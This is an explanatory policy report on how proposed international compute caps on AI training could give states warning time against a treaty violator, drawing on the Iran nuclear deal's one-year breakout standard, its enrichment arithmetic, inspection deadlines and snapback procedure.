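# Warning time from compute caps and what states could do with it

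## What a compute cap is and why it might give warning

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. It can limit the computation used to train a model, the number of AI chips anyone may hold, or both. No international cap is in force. Several groups have drafted one since early 2025, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control. Their drafts raise an old question from arms control about how long everyone else would have to respond if a state broke the agreement.

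A compute cap might give warning because training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. The chips take time to acquire, and hiding them gets harder as their number grows. If a cap holds every state well below the amount of computation at which AI becomes dangerous, a state that decides to cheat has to gather chips, house and power them, and run them for weeks or months. Other governments can use that time to protest, impose sanctions or intervene. This reasoning depends on cheating being slow and somebody noticing it, not on the parties trusting each other. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on the same reasoning, with a standard of one year between a decision to break out and having enough uranium for one bomb.

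### Training compute and the chips behind it

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers through an enormous series of arithmetic steps. Each step, such as a multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the size of one of 10^24. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips working together.

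Total training compute is a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the training compute of top models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years. They prefer a compute limit to one based on tests for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss failures that nobody thought to look for and because regulators can check compute before the model exists. They concede that better training methods make any fixed limit go out of date.

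Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. A hundred H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container.

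Controlling these chips is plausible because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. They also judge that a secret factory for frontier chips is out of reach for now because it would be so large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

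Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large-scale compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, costly and hard to produce, whereas anyone can copy software and send it across a border for almost nothing. He thinks chips may be easier to govern than uranium, because manufacturers can build locks into them, such as a requirement for a fresh licence after a set amount of computation. The comparison is weaker for chips that buyers already have, because monitoring factories doesn't help locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

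### What a cap could limit

The simplest cap sets a ceiling on the total FLOP of any single training run. On its own, it gives little warning because it doesn't limit how much hardware a company can have. A company that uses a huge data centre to answer customers' questions could switch the same chips to a forbidden training run without buying anything.

A cap on chip holdings limits the hardware available for cheating. It might limit the size or speed of a cluster, or the total number of chips a country may own. Scher and colleagues' draft combines such a cap with a ceiling on training runs. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and inspectors inside those facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would otherwise let the same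 chips produce stronger models every year.

Under a full pause, developers stop making more capable models, whatever the size of the training run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a domestic version in which American companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside users. The paper treats this as a stopgap until finer controls are ready. A pause is easy to state and comparatively easy to check, but unless it also covers hardware, the stock of chips that could later be used for rapid development keeps growing.

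Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found compute thresholds in four. These are the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's proposal, and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training runs prohibited above | Monitoring or licence required above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
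| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second; licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second; licence from 10^18 |

The strictest and loosest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little agreement there is on where danger begins. A lower ceiling leaves more distance from the danger but covers more ordinary work. The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose is below the compute used to train today's leading models, but it would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The 10^25 figure is less firm than the table suggests, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of a first ceiling that would trigger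 closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition.

The warning time comes from dividing a ceiling on total FLOP by a limit on speed. A cluster at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s, would need a little over three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about 116 days. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, so the true times would be longer. But these figures assume a violator who exceeds the ceiling on training while respecting the limit on hardware. A state that ignored both and used a million H100s could finish the 10^27 run in about twelve days. The number of chips a violator can obtain therefore matters at least as much as the number written into the treaty.

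### From breakout time to usable time

Breakout means breaking an agreement's limits to reach the capability the agreement exists to prevent. The breakout endpoint is the achievement that counts as success. For a nuclear deal, that can be a quantity of uranium, which inspectors know how to weigh. For AI, it would be something like a model of a given capability, and nobody can yet say with confidence how much compute that takes. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty exists to prevent superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task), say it is unclear how long it would take to get there from the current frontier.

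Breakout time is the time from the start of the violation to the endpoint. Other governments do not get all of it, because the clock starts when the cheating does, whether or not anybody is looking. The detection delay is the time from the start of the violation to the first credible sign of it. What remains is warning time, and part of that goes on making sure the sign is real and on choosing a response. Only the rest is usable time:

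warning time = breakout time − detection delay

usable time = warning time − time to confirm − time to decide

Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs 12 months to reach the endpoint. Foreign intelligence services detect the first credible sign after 4 months, which leaves 8 months of warning. They take 1 month to confirm it, and governments take another month to agree on what to do. The usable time is then 6 months, half of the original 12.

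If the breakout time is halved from 12 months to 6, the delays stay the same, because intelligence agencies and cabinets don't work faster just because the violator does. Subtracting the delays of 4 months, 1 month and 1 month then leaves no usable time. An estimate of breakout time is therefore of little use without estimates of the delays.

Secrecy matters as much as speed. If a government expels the inspectors and announces that it is leaving the deal, other states have nothing to detect and little to confirm, so they have about 11 of the same 12 months to respond. Covert breakout, which uses hidden facilities instead of declared ones, is known in the nuclear literature as "sneak-out". It will often be slower because hidden sites have to stay small, but it can still leave other states less time to respond. If a covert project takes 18 months and goes unnoticed for 15, they have one month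 left after confirming the breakout and deciding what to do.

The remaining time must also be long enough for the chosen response to work. A six-month window, for example, is too short for sanctions that take nine months to hurt.

### Where things stand in late 2026

These calculations concern agreements that do not exist. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues admitted that there was not yet the political will for the one they proposed. They believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further progress in AI would weaken it. They said it had to be international because a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years.

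The idea of slowing down AI moved much closer to ordinary politics in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 and opens all AI research to public view. They also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each can destroy or disable the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. The group recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen.

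In the same month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Lifland and colleagues quote its request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask for a cap.

In September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow the rate of improvement, though he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought that, of the agreements rival governments might reach, a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses was the most feasible, shared testing before release was harder,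 and a speed limit on AI that improves itself was harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow, but President Trump objected.

In the newest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI. He repeated that a stop or pause was infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Warning time is meant to ease that last worry, because a government that can count on six months' notice of cheating has less to lose by holding back than one that expects none. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed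 Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. A waiting period may have merits as a safety measure, but it does not limit chips or training runs, so it does not put anyone further from the danger line.

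Governments have done less. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, though nobody had said which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries might one day use such a channel to accuse each other of exceeding a compute cap, but no cap exists yet.

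Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. That week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Such export controls restrict one country without its consent and leave the other free to build, so they are not a compute cap in the sense of an agreed limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

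## How the Iran deal's one-year breakout time was set and calculated

The 2015 Iran deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited how much enriched uranium Iran could hold and which machines it could use to make more. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. American officials measured the deal's effect by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. They put it at two or three months before the deal and about a year under it. Outsiders could recalculate this figure from the reports of inspectors, who counted the machines and weighed the uranium.

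### Enrichment and separative work

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power plants and to at least 90 percent for a weapon. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier uranium-238 collects at the wall. A former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how Iran operates it.

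Analysts usually define "enough for one bomb" as the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. This is 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. About 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent contains that much, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center.

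Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort of enrichment, and a centrifuge is rated by how many SWU it delivers in a year. Most of the effort comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the other atoms leaves 200 at a concentration of 3.5 percent, which is reactor fuel. Removing another 165 brings the concentration to 20 percent, and removing 27 more brings it close to weapons grade. A stock of low-enriched uranium is therefore "stored enrichment work", as FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, put it in an early-2015 critique of the talks, borrowing the phrase from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser.

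### From the deal's limits to twelve months

The deal let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges installed, all IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. For 10 years, only 5,060 of these, at the Natanz plant, could enrich uranium. The other 1,044 were at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where the deal banned uranium for 15 years. Iran could hold at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, measured as gas and enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

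The clearest public version of the arithmetic is in the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. It assumes a bomb core of 16 kg, the size in a design that Iraq pursued in the 1980s, and a 20 percent loss in processing, so Iran would have to enrich 20 kg. Starting from natural uranium, that takes about 4,000 SWU. Production records from Natanz imply that an IR-1 delivered 0.79 SWU a year on average. The breakout time is then

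work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year) = 4,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.79) = 1.0 year

If Iran also used the installed machines at Fordow, the answer would be 10 months. If it started from low-enriched uranium, it would need 1,053 kg of gas at 3.5 percent but only 955 SWU. The standard formula for separative work gives this figure:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

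F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The 1,053 kg of gas contains 712 kg of uranium. Enriching it yields 20 kg of product at 90 percent and 692 kg of waste at 1 percent, so the sum is 35 + 3,116 − 2,196 = 955.

| IR-1 centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from ample 3.5 percent uranium |
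|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (installed under the deal) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (enriching under the deal) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

The limit on low-enriched uranium got less attention than the limit on centrifuges, but it accounted for most of the increase in breakout time. Removing the uranium multiplies the time by four, whereas cutting the centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 less than doubles it. The uranium limit was also easier to undo. Iran would go on making about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month, according to Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the US Senate. It therefore had to dilute or export a third of its allowance every month. If it stopped, it would have the full 1,053 kg in seven or eight months, and its breakout time would fall below three months. FPRI warned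 that Iran could begin by faking a breakdown or a delayed shipment, whereas it would have to install extra centrifuges in front of inspectors.

The Wisconsin Project's twelve-month estimate leaves out the 300 kg that Iran could keep. On the same assumptions, that stock would yield 5.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium for about 270 SWU. The remaining 14.3 kg would have to come from natural uranium and would take about 2,860 SWU, bringing the total time to a little over nine months. But a 16 kg core is smaller than a significant quantity, which is the amount Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's head of safeguards, used in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He estimated that it would take about 5,000 SWU and that an IR-1 produces between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. On his figures, and counting the 300 kg, breakout with 5,060 machines would take between 10 and 13 months. The official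 estimate of one year was therefore a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence was not precise enough to support it to the nearest month.

The US government did not publish its full calculation. According to *Uranium*, the calculation relied on the IR-1's observed performance, which was several times below the theoretical maximum, and on the centrifuges' existing arrangement, which did not suit the production of weapons-grade uranium. In March 2015, Heinonen used the limits then reported in the press, 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg, and calculated a breakout time of only seven to eight months. He asked which parameters the Americans were using.

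Better centrifuges shorten breakout time in direct proportion to their output. The IR-2m, a newer model, achieved about 3.7 SWU a year in production, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The deal moved Iran's 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges, which together could do nearly as much work as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s, into monitored storage. The official one-year estimate assumed they would stay there. The institute thought Iran would probably reinstall them in a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

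Reinstalling the older machines would help Iran less. About 13,000 IR-1s also went into storage, but Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* notes that Iran installed only about 5,000 in its first year of rapid expansion and 6,000 in its second. Centrifuges break if technicians rush the work, and inspectors would almost certainly notice thousands of machines being reinstalled. These obstacles matter more for 13,000 IR-1s than for a thousand IR-2ms. Without better machines, Iran would need a huge plant to return to a very short breakout. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with the stock held at 300 kg, a four-week breakout would take 65,000 IR-1s, thirteen times the permitted number.

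The estimate of two to three months for breakout before the deal was no firmer. *Uranium* assumes that Iran would run all of its roughly 19,500 installed centrifuges and use its whole stock of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen estimated about four to six weeks for nearly the same machines and stock. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the same two to three months for the period before the interim agreement of November 2013. Iran then also had about 200 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20 percent, which takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran later diluted or converted that material, so the estimate should have changed. By all these estimates, the deal still made breakout time several times longer.

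### Where the year came from

A year had seemed a comfortable margin for some time. Gary Samore, who was President Obama's chief adviser on weapons of mass destruction until January 2013, said while in that post that Iran would take "roughly a year" to make weapons-grade material and that this was a very long time (Associated Press, *Iran Needs Year to Develop Nuclear Weapon*).

After leaving government, he turned the estimate into a negotiating position. In Bloomberg's *Obama Weapons Expert*, a February 18, 2014 interview, he said that the administration would "settle for" a year between Iran deciding to build a bomb and having the material for it, because a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". He thought a one-year breakout time would leave Iran with a couple of thousand centrifuges, and expected Iran to refuse.

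Other figures were still under discussion that spring. In *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014), Robert Einhorn, who had advised the State Department on the issue until mid-2013, came closest to basing the breakout time on how long governments would need to respond. He expected them to try diplomacy first, through the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council, and then new sanctions. He thought these steps could take "many months", and that a later use of force would look legitimate only if governments had tried them. But he did not estimate a total. He wrote that there was "no definite answer" to how long breakout should take, because a shorter time could still deter Iran if it expected quick detection and a severe response. His own range was six to twelve months, which he thought would allow Iran between 2,000 and 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges.

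In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee that he would aim for a breakout time of more than a year but might accept six to twelve months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). At a meeting in Washington the next month, Einhorn said that some people wanted six months or less and others as much as two years, and that the choice would be "a political judgment".

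By October, Kerry was saying that the negotiators had pledged a breakout time of at least a year because it "gives us the opportunity to respond" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Interview at Washington Ideas Forum*). Samore had tied the year to bombing, but Kerry did not say what the response would be. It could be anything from a protest to a war, which made it easier for governments that disagreed about using force to agree on the target. In early 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the one-year breakout time the negotiators' "key red line".

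Chin and Lincy (2015) traced this history in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* and concluded that the rationale for the year "is not clear". They thought the working assumption was that governments would detect the violation, impose sanctions and use force if the sanctions failed. None of the officials said how many months each step would take. A year doesn't closely match the time needed for either sanctions or force. FPRI argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, while critics of the deal doubted that new sanctions could work within twelve months. Samore, quoted by FPRI, said negotiators needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

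The course of the bargaining supports him. According to FPRI, the United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges, and by early 2015 the press was reporting figures between 4,000 and 6,500. The final limit was 5,060, more than twice the number Samore had thought compatible with a one-year breakout time. Negotiators kept the breakout time at a year by cutting the uranium stock instead. Defense One compares the limits to sliders that could be moved in opposite directions without changing the breakout time. The negotiators had instructions to secure a year and maintain it for a decade or more. Politics had therefore set the one-year target, and negotiators used the arithmetic to find combinations of limits that would meet it. Einhorn's reasoning shows that a year was a sensible choice for the Iran deal, but not that it is the right standard for anything else, including a compute cap.

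### What the number left out

Breakout time ended when Iran had enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, build the rest of the bomb around it and, for most purposes, fit the result to a missile. Former US officials have said this would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association, and an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 implied well over a year. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2010 that it would take three or four years, including the missile. Breakout time left this work out, so it made a usable weapon look closer than it was. But governments had good reason to stop at the uranium, because enrichment needs a large plant, while a team can build a bomb in small workshops that are hard to find. If governments waited for the later stages, they might no longer know where the material was.

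The calculation also covered only one bomb. Samore considered an open dash the least likely scenario, since Iran would be risking everything for a single untested device. If Iran used its first bomb in a test, it would have nothing left to deter an attack. FPRI noted that enough material for two bombs would suffice only if the test succeeded, and two North Korean tests in a row had failed. It thought even three would be risky, given Iran's poor record of getting things right the first time. At the permitted capacity, each further bomb would take roughly another year, so the one-bomb standard understated how long Iran would need to build a useful arsenal. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* adds that a longer effort would give others more chances to detect and stop it.

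The calculation also understates the time Iran would have needed because it assumes that everything works from the first day. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium. It would have had to rearrange its centrifuges to do so, and some would have broken. The risk of technical failure also matters for deterrence, since Iranian leaders could not count on finishing in twelve months even if foreign analysts had calculated correctly.

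Some of the assumptions, however, made breakout look slower than it might be. Apart from the stored IR-2ms, the most important was the amount of uranium in a bomb. The Wisconsin Project cites experts who believe that moderately skilled designers could build a bomb with 7 kg if they accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. By the Project's own figures for output and losses, that would cut the breakout time from twelve months to a little over five. Brookings replies that a country that had risked so much for its first bomb would use enough material to be sure it worked. That argument is persuasive for a first bomb, but it depends on a guess about how cautious Iran would be.

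The breakout estimate's most serious omission was hidden sites. Samore told the news agency IPS (in a report carried by Common Dreams) that analysts can calculate breakout only for plants where they know the number and type of centrifuges. He and the US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant. Iran had tried this at Natanz and Fordow, but foreign governments exposed both plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) called the American focus on breakout "misplaced" because the IAEA is very good at watching declared material, so a rational cheater would avoid using it.

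A secret plant would probably be slower than Natanz, so Iran would need more than the official year to break out there, but other states could get less than a year's warning if they detected the plant late. Advanced centrifuges make detection harder because they allow smaller plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the IR-8, which had not yet enriched any uranium in 2016, might deliver about 13 SWU a year. At that rate, 300 IR-8s in a hidden hall could do about as much work as the 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz.

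The figure also covered only uranium. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, and Iran was building a reactor at Arak that would have been well suited to making it. In separate provisions of the deal, Iran agreed to redesign the reactor so that it would produce little plutonium, and to send the used fuel abroad.

### Inspections and the 24-day limit

The deal paired its limits with unusually close monitoring so that violations would be detected quickly. Inspectors were at the enrichment plants and uranium stores every day, according to Defense One. Iran kept its surplus centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. It also had to buy sensitive nuclear equipment through an approved channel, in which other governments had 30 days to reject a sale. This requirement was aimed at secret plants, which would need such equipment too.

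The IAEA could also ask to visit places that Iran had not declared. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have with the agency, inspectors can visit a suspicious site in as little as 24 hours, but a government that refuses faces no immediate penalty. Under the deal, refusal could lead to the return of sanctions, but inspectors might have to wait longer for access. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a dispute over access, the commission of parties to the deal then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to comply. Albright was told that the 24-day total was a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and other governments' preference for a few days at most.

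Albright, who took no position for or against the deal, believed that 24 days would be enough to hide some activities. Iran could probably clear out a test site for high explosives, a small centrifuge workshop, or an enrichment hall with tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges. It would struggle to hide a reactor or a plant with thousands of centrifuges, or to remove the traces of large-scale uranium processing. Past cases support both judgments. Iran spent months in 2003 cleaning Kalaye Electric, a secret centrifuge laboratory, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in a ventilation duct it had forgotten to replace. At Lavizan-Shian, an alleged military research site, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away the soil, and the agency found no nuclear material.

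Losing 24 days out of a year is a small loss. The larger danger was that Iran would use those days to remove the evidence, leaving other governments suspicious but unable to prove a violation. The 24-day limit also didn't cover the time before the agency had a site to ask about, which could be much longer and which the deal could not limit.

Heinonen's Washington Institute paper gives rough figures for the rest of the delay. If Iran did not try to conceal a violation at a declared plant, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act, leaving about eleven months of a one-year breakout. If Iran did conceal it, the agency might have to rely on swabs from the plant. Laboratories would take at least two months to analyse them, and a second round of samples and questions would add at least another month. That would leave about nine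 months, not counting the time the board would need to act. Heinonen gave no such figure for a secret plant, but noted that the Soviet centrifuge programme ran undetected for years despite a tremendous intelligence effort to find it.

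## How the one-year window was judged and what happened to it

Critics of the Iran deal argued in 2014 and 2015 that a one-year breakout time was too short, because governments would spend most of it disagreeing with each other. Defenders replied that a year was several times the margin before the deal, and that the deal contained a way around the disagreement. No breakout occurred, so whether a year was enough was never settled. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits openly and in stages, and within five years its breakout time was down to days.

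### The critics' calendar

*The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post op-ed by Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh published on March 22, 2015, described the steps between a first sign of cheating and a response. Michael Hayden had run the CIA, and Ray Takeyh was an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. In their main example, American intelligence spots the violation. Several agencies, the Energy Department and the national nuclear laboratories would then want to examine the evidence, and it could take months for the director of national intelligence to be confident enough to take a case to the president.

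The United States would next give the evidence to the IAEA, leaving out whatever might expose its sources. The agency would ask Iran for access. Iran would dispute the evidence and perhaps offer partial access but withhold key data and people, which could also take months. The United States would then have to win over the other parties, including Russia and China, and negotiate a text in the Security Council. The op-ed allowed "at least a few more months" for this. New sanctions could only then begin to hurt Iran's economy, which the deal had just reopened to trade.

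The critics gave only rough durations, and none for how long sanctions would take to work. If "months" means two or three and "a few" means three, the steps they timed add up to between seven and nine months. That would leave three to five months of the year for sanctions to change Iran's policy, minus the time it took to notice the violation.

The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, from late 2014, attributed the delay more to politics than to procedure. Negotiators who had spent years on a deal would be reluctant to conclude that Iran was breaking it. The article cited recent disputes under the interim agreement as evidence of how a violation would probably be handled. When an independent institute reported that Iran had fed gas into a newer centrifuge, the IR-5, the United States told Iran to stop, and Iran replied that such tests were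 not a violation. American experts also disagreed about whether buying parts for the Arak reactor broke the interim agreement or only the UN sanctions.

Both articles predicted that Iran would cheat in small steps. It had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to 19,000 that way, and no single step had seemed worth a crisis. This was a more serious objection than the slowness of committees, because governments may never agree that the year has begun if a state exceeds its limits a little at a time.

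Even a prompt and unanimous decision might not have helped. The Wisconsin Project cited the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" that new sanctions could, within a year, reverse a decision to build a bomb. He argued that a government willing to break out in front of inspectors would already have accepted the financial cost. The Wisconsin Project concluded that the one-year standard depended on a threat of military force, whether or not its supporters admitted it. Hayden and his co-authors doubted that threat too, since the United States had never used force to punish a violation of an arms-control agreement.

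### The defence, and how snapback worked

The defenders' best argument was that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year. If governments needed nine months to respond, as critics argued, the earlier breakout time was far too short, and a year gave them a chance. The critics' own estimate was therefore a reason to support the deal unless a stricter one was available. Many critics believed that more pressure would have produced a stricter deal, but nobody can check this.

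Defenders could also say that the calendar described the wrong kind of violation. Its long delays come from secret intelligence about a disputed site. Inspectors at the declared plants would see a violation for themselves, so there would be less to authenticate. The steps could also overlap, because American agencies could keep checking evidence while the IAEA asked for access. A year was ample for those willing to use force, and Iran would still have to build a bomb once it had the uranium.

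For governments that preferred sanctions, the deal offered snapback. Normally the Security Council can impose sanctions only by passing a resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Snapback turned the vote around. The Council would vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, so any permanent member that wanted them back could block that resolution. The deal and Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, laid down the steps:

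1. A party that believes another is breaking the deal complains to the Joint Commission, the body on which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. Foreign ministers then have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion during the same period.
3. If the dispute continues, the commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
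4. A party that is still dissatisfied, and considers the violation significant, notifies the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
5. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
6. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the earlier UN sanctions return automatically.

The whole procedure takes at most 65 days, unless the parties agree to extend the early stages. Comparing the deal's deadlines with the critics' estimates shows which delays the negotiators had dealt with.

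| Stage | Estimate in *The Iran Time Bomb* | Longest time under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies check the evidence | "months" | no limit |
| The IAEA seeks access to a suspicious site | "months" | 24 days |
| Governments argue and the Security Council acts | "at least a few more months" | 65 days |
| Sanctions change Iran's policy | no figure | no limit |

The negotiators had set deadlines totaling 89 days for the two stages where Iran and its friends could stall. If American agencies took three months to reach a conclusion and everyone else used every day allowed, about half of the year would remain for sanctions to work, minus the delay in detection. That is more time than the critics' timeline left, but it doesn't address Goldston's view that sanctions would fail even with a full year.

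Snapback was also too drastic for the violations critics expected. It brought back all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had stated in the deal itself that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. A government that used snapback over a few surplus centrifuges would probably lose the inspections as well. Snapback could be used only once, and the right to use it would expire in October 2025.

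### The objection that the limits would expire

Critics worried as much about the end of the deal as about cheating. President Obama conceded that by years 13 to 15 Iran's breakout time could shrink "almost down to zero". Based on the deal's text, the Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that breakout time would be about 10 weeks from year 13 and under 3 weeks by year 16, even if Iran complied fully.

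Its estimate depends on two limits that end at different times. The cap on the number of centrifuges lasted 10 years, but from year 9 Iran could build 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year for later use. The center treated each year's output as equal to 4,400 IR-1s, so five years of production plus the original 5,060 machines would come to about 27,000 IR-1s by the end of year 13. The uranium stock would still be limited to 300 kg. With that stock, 65,000 machines would need four weeks, so 27,000 would need just under 10.

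After year 15, the limit on Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium would end too. By the end of year 16, Iran could have 1,800 kg of it and the equivalent of about 40,000 IR-1 centrifuges. With that much uranium, Iran could break out in four weeks using 30,000 centrifuges, or in about three weeks using 40,000. If Iran kept its stock at 300 kg, a four-week breakout would not be possible until year 22.

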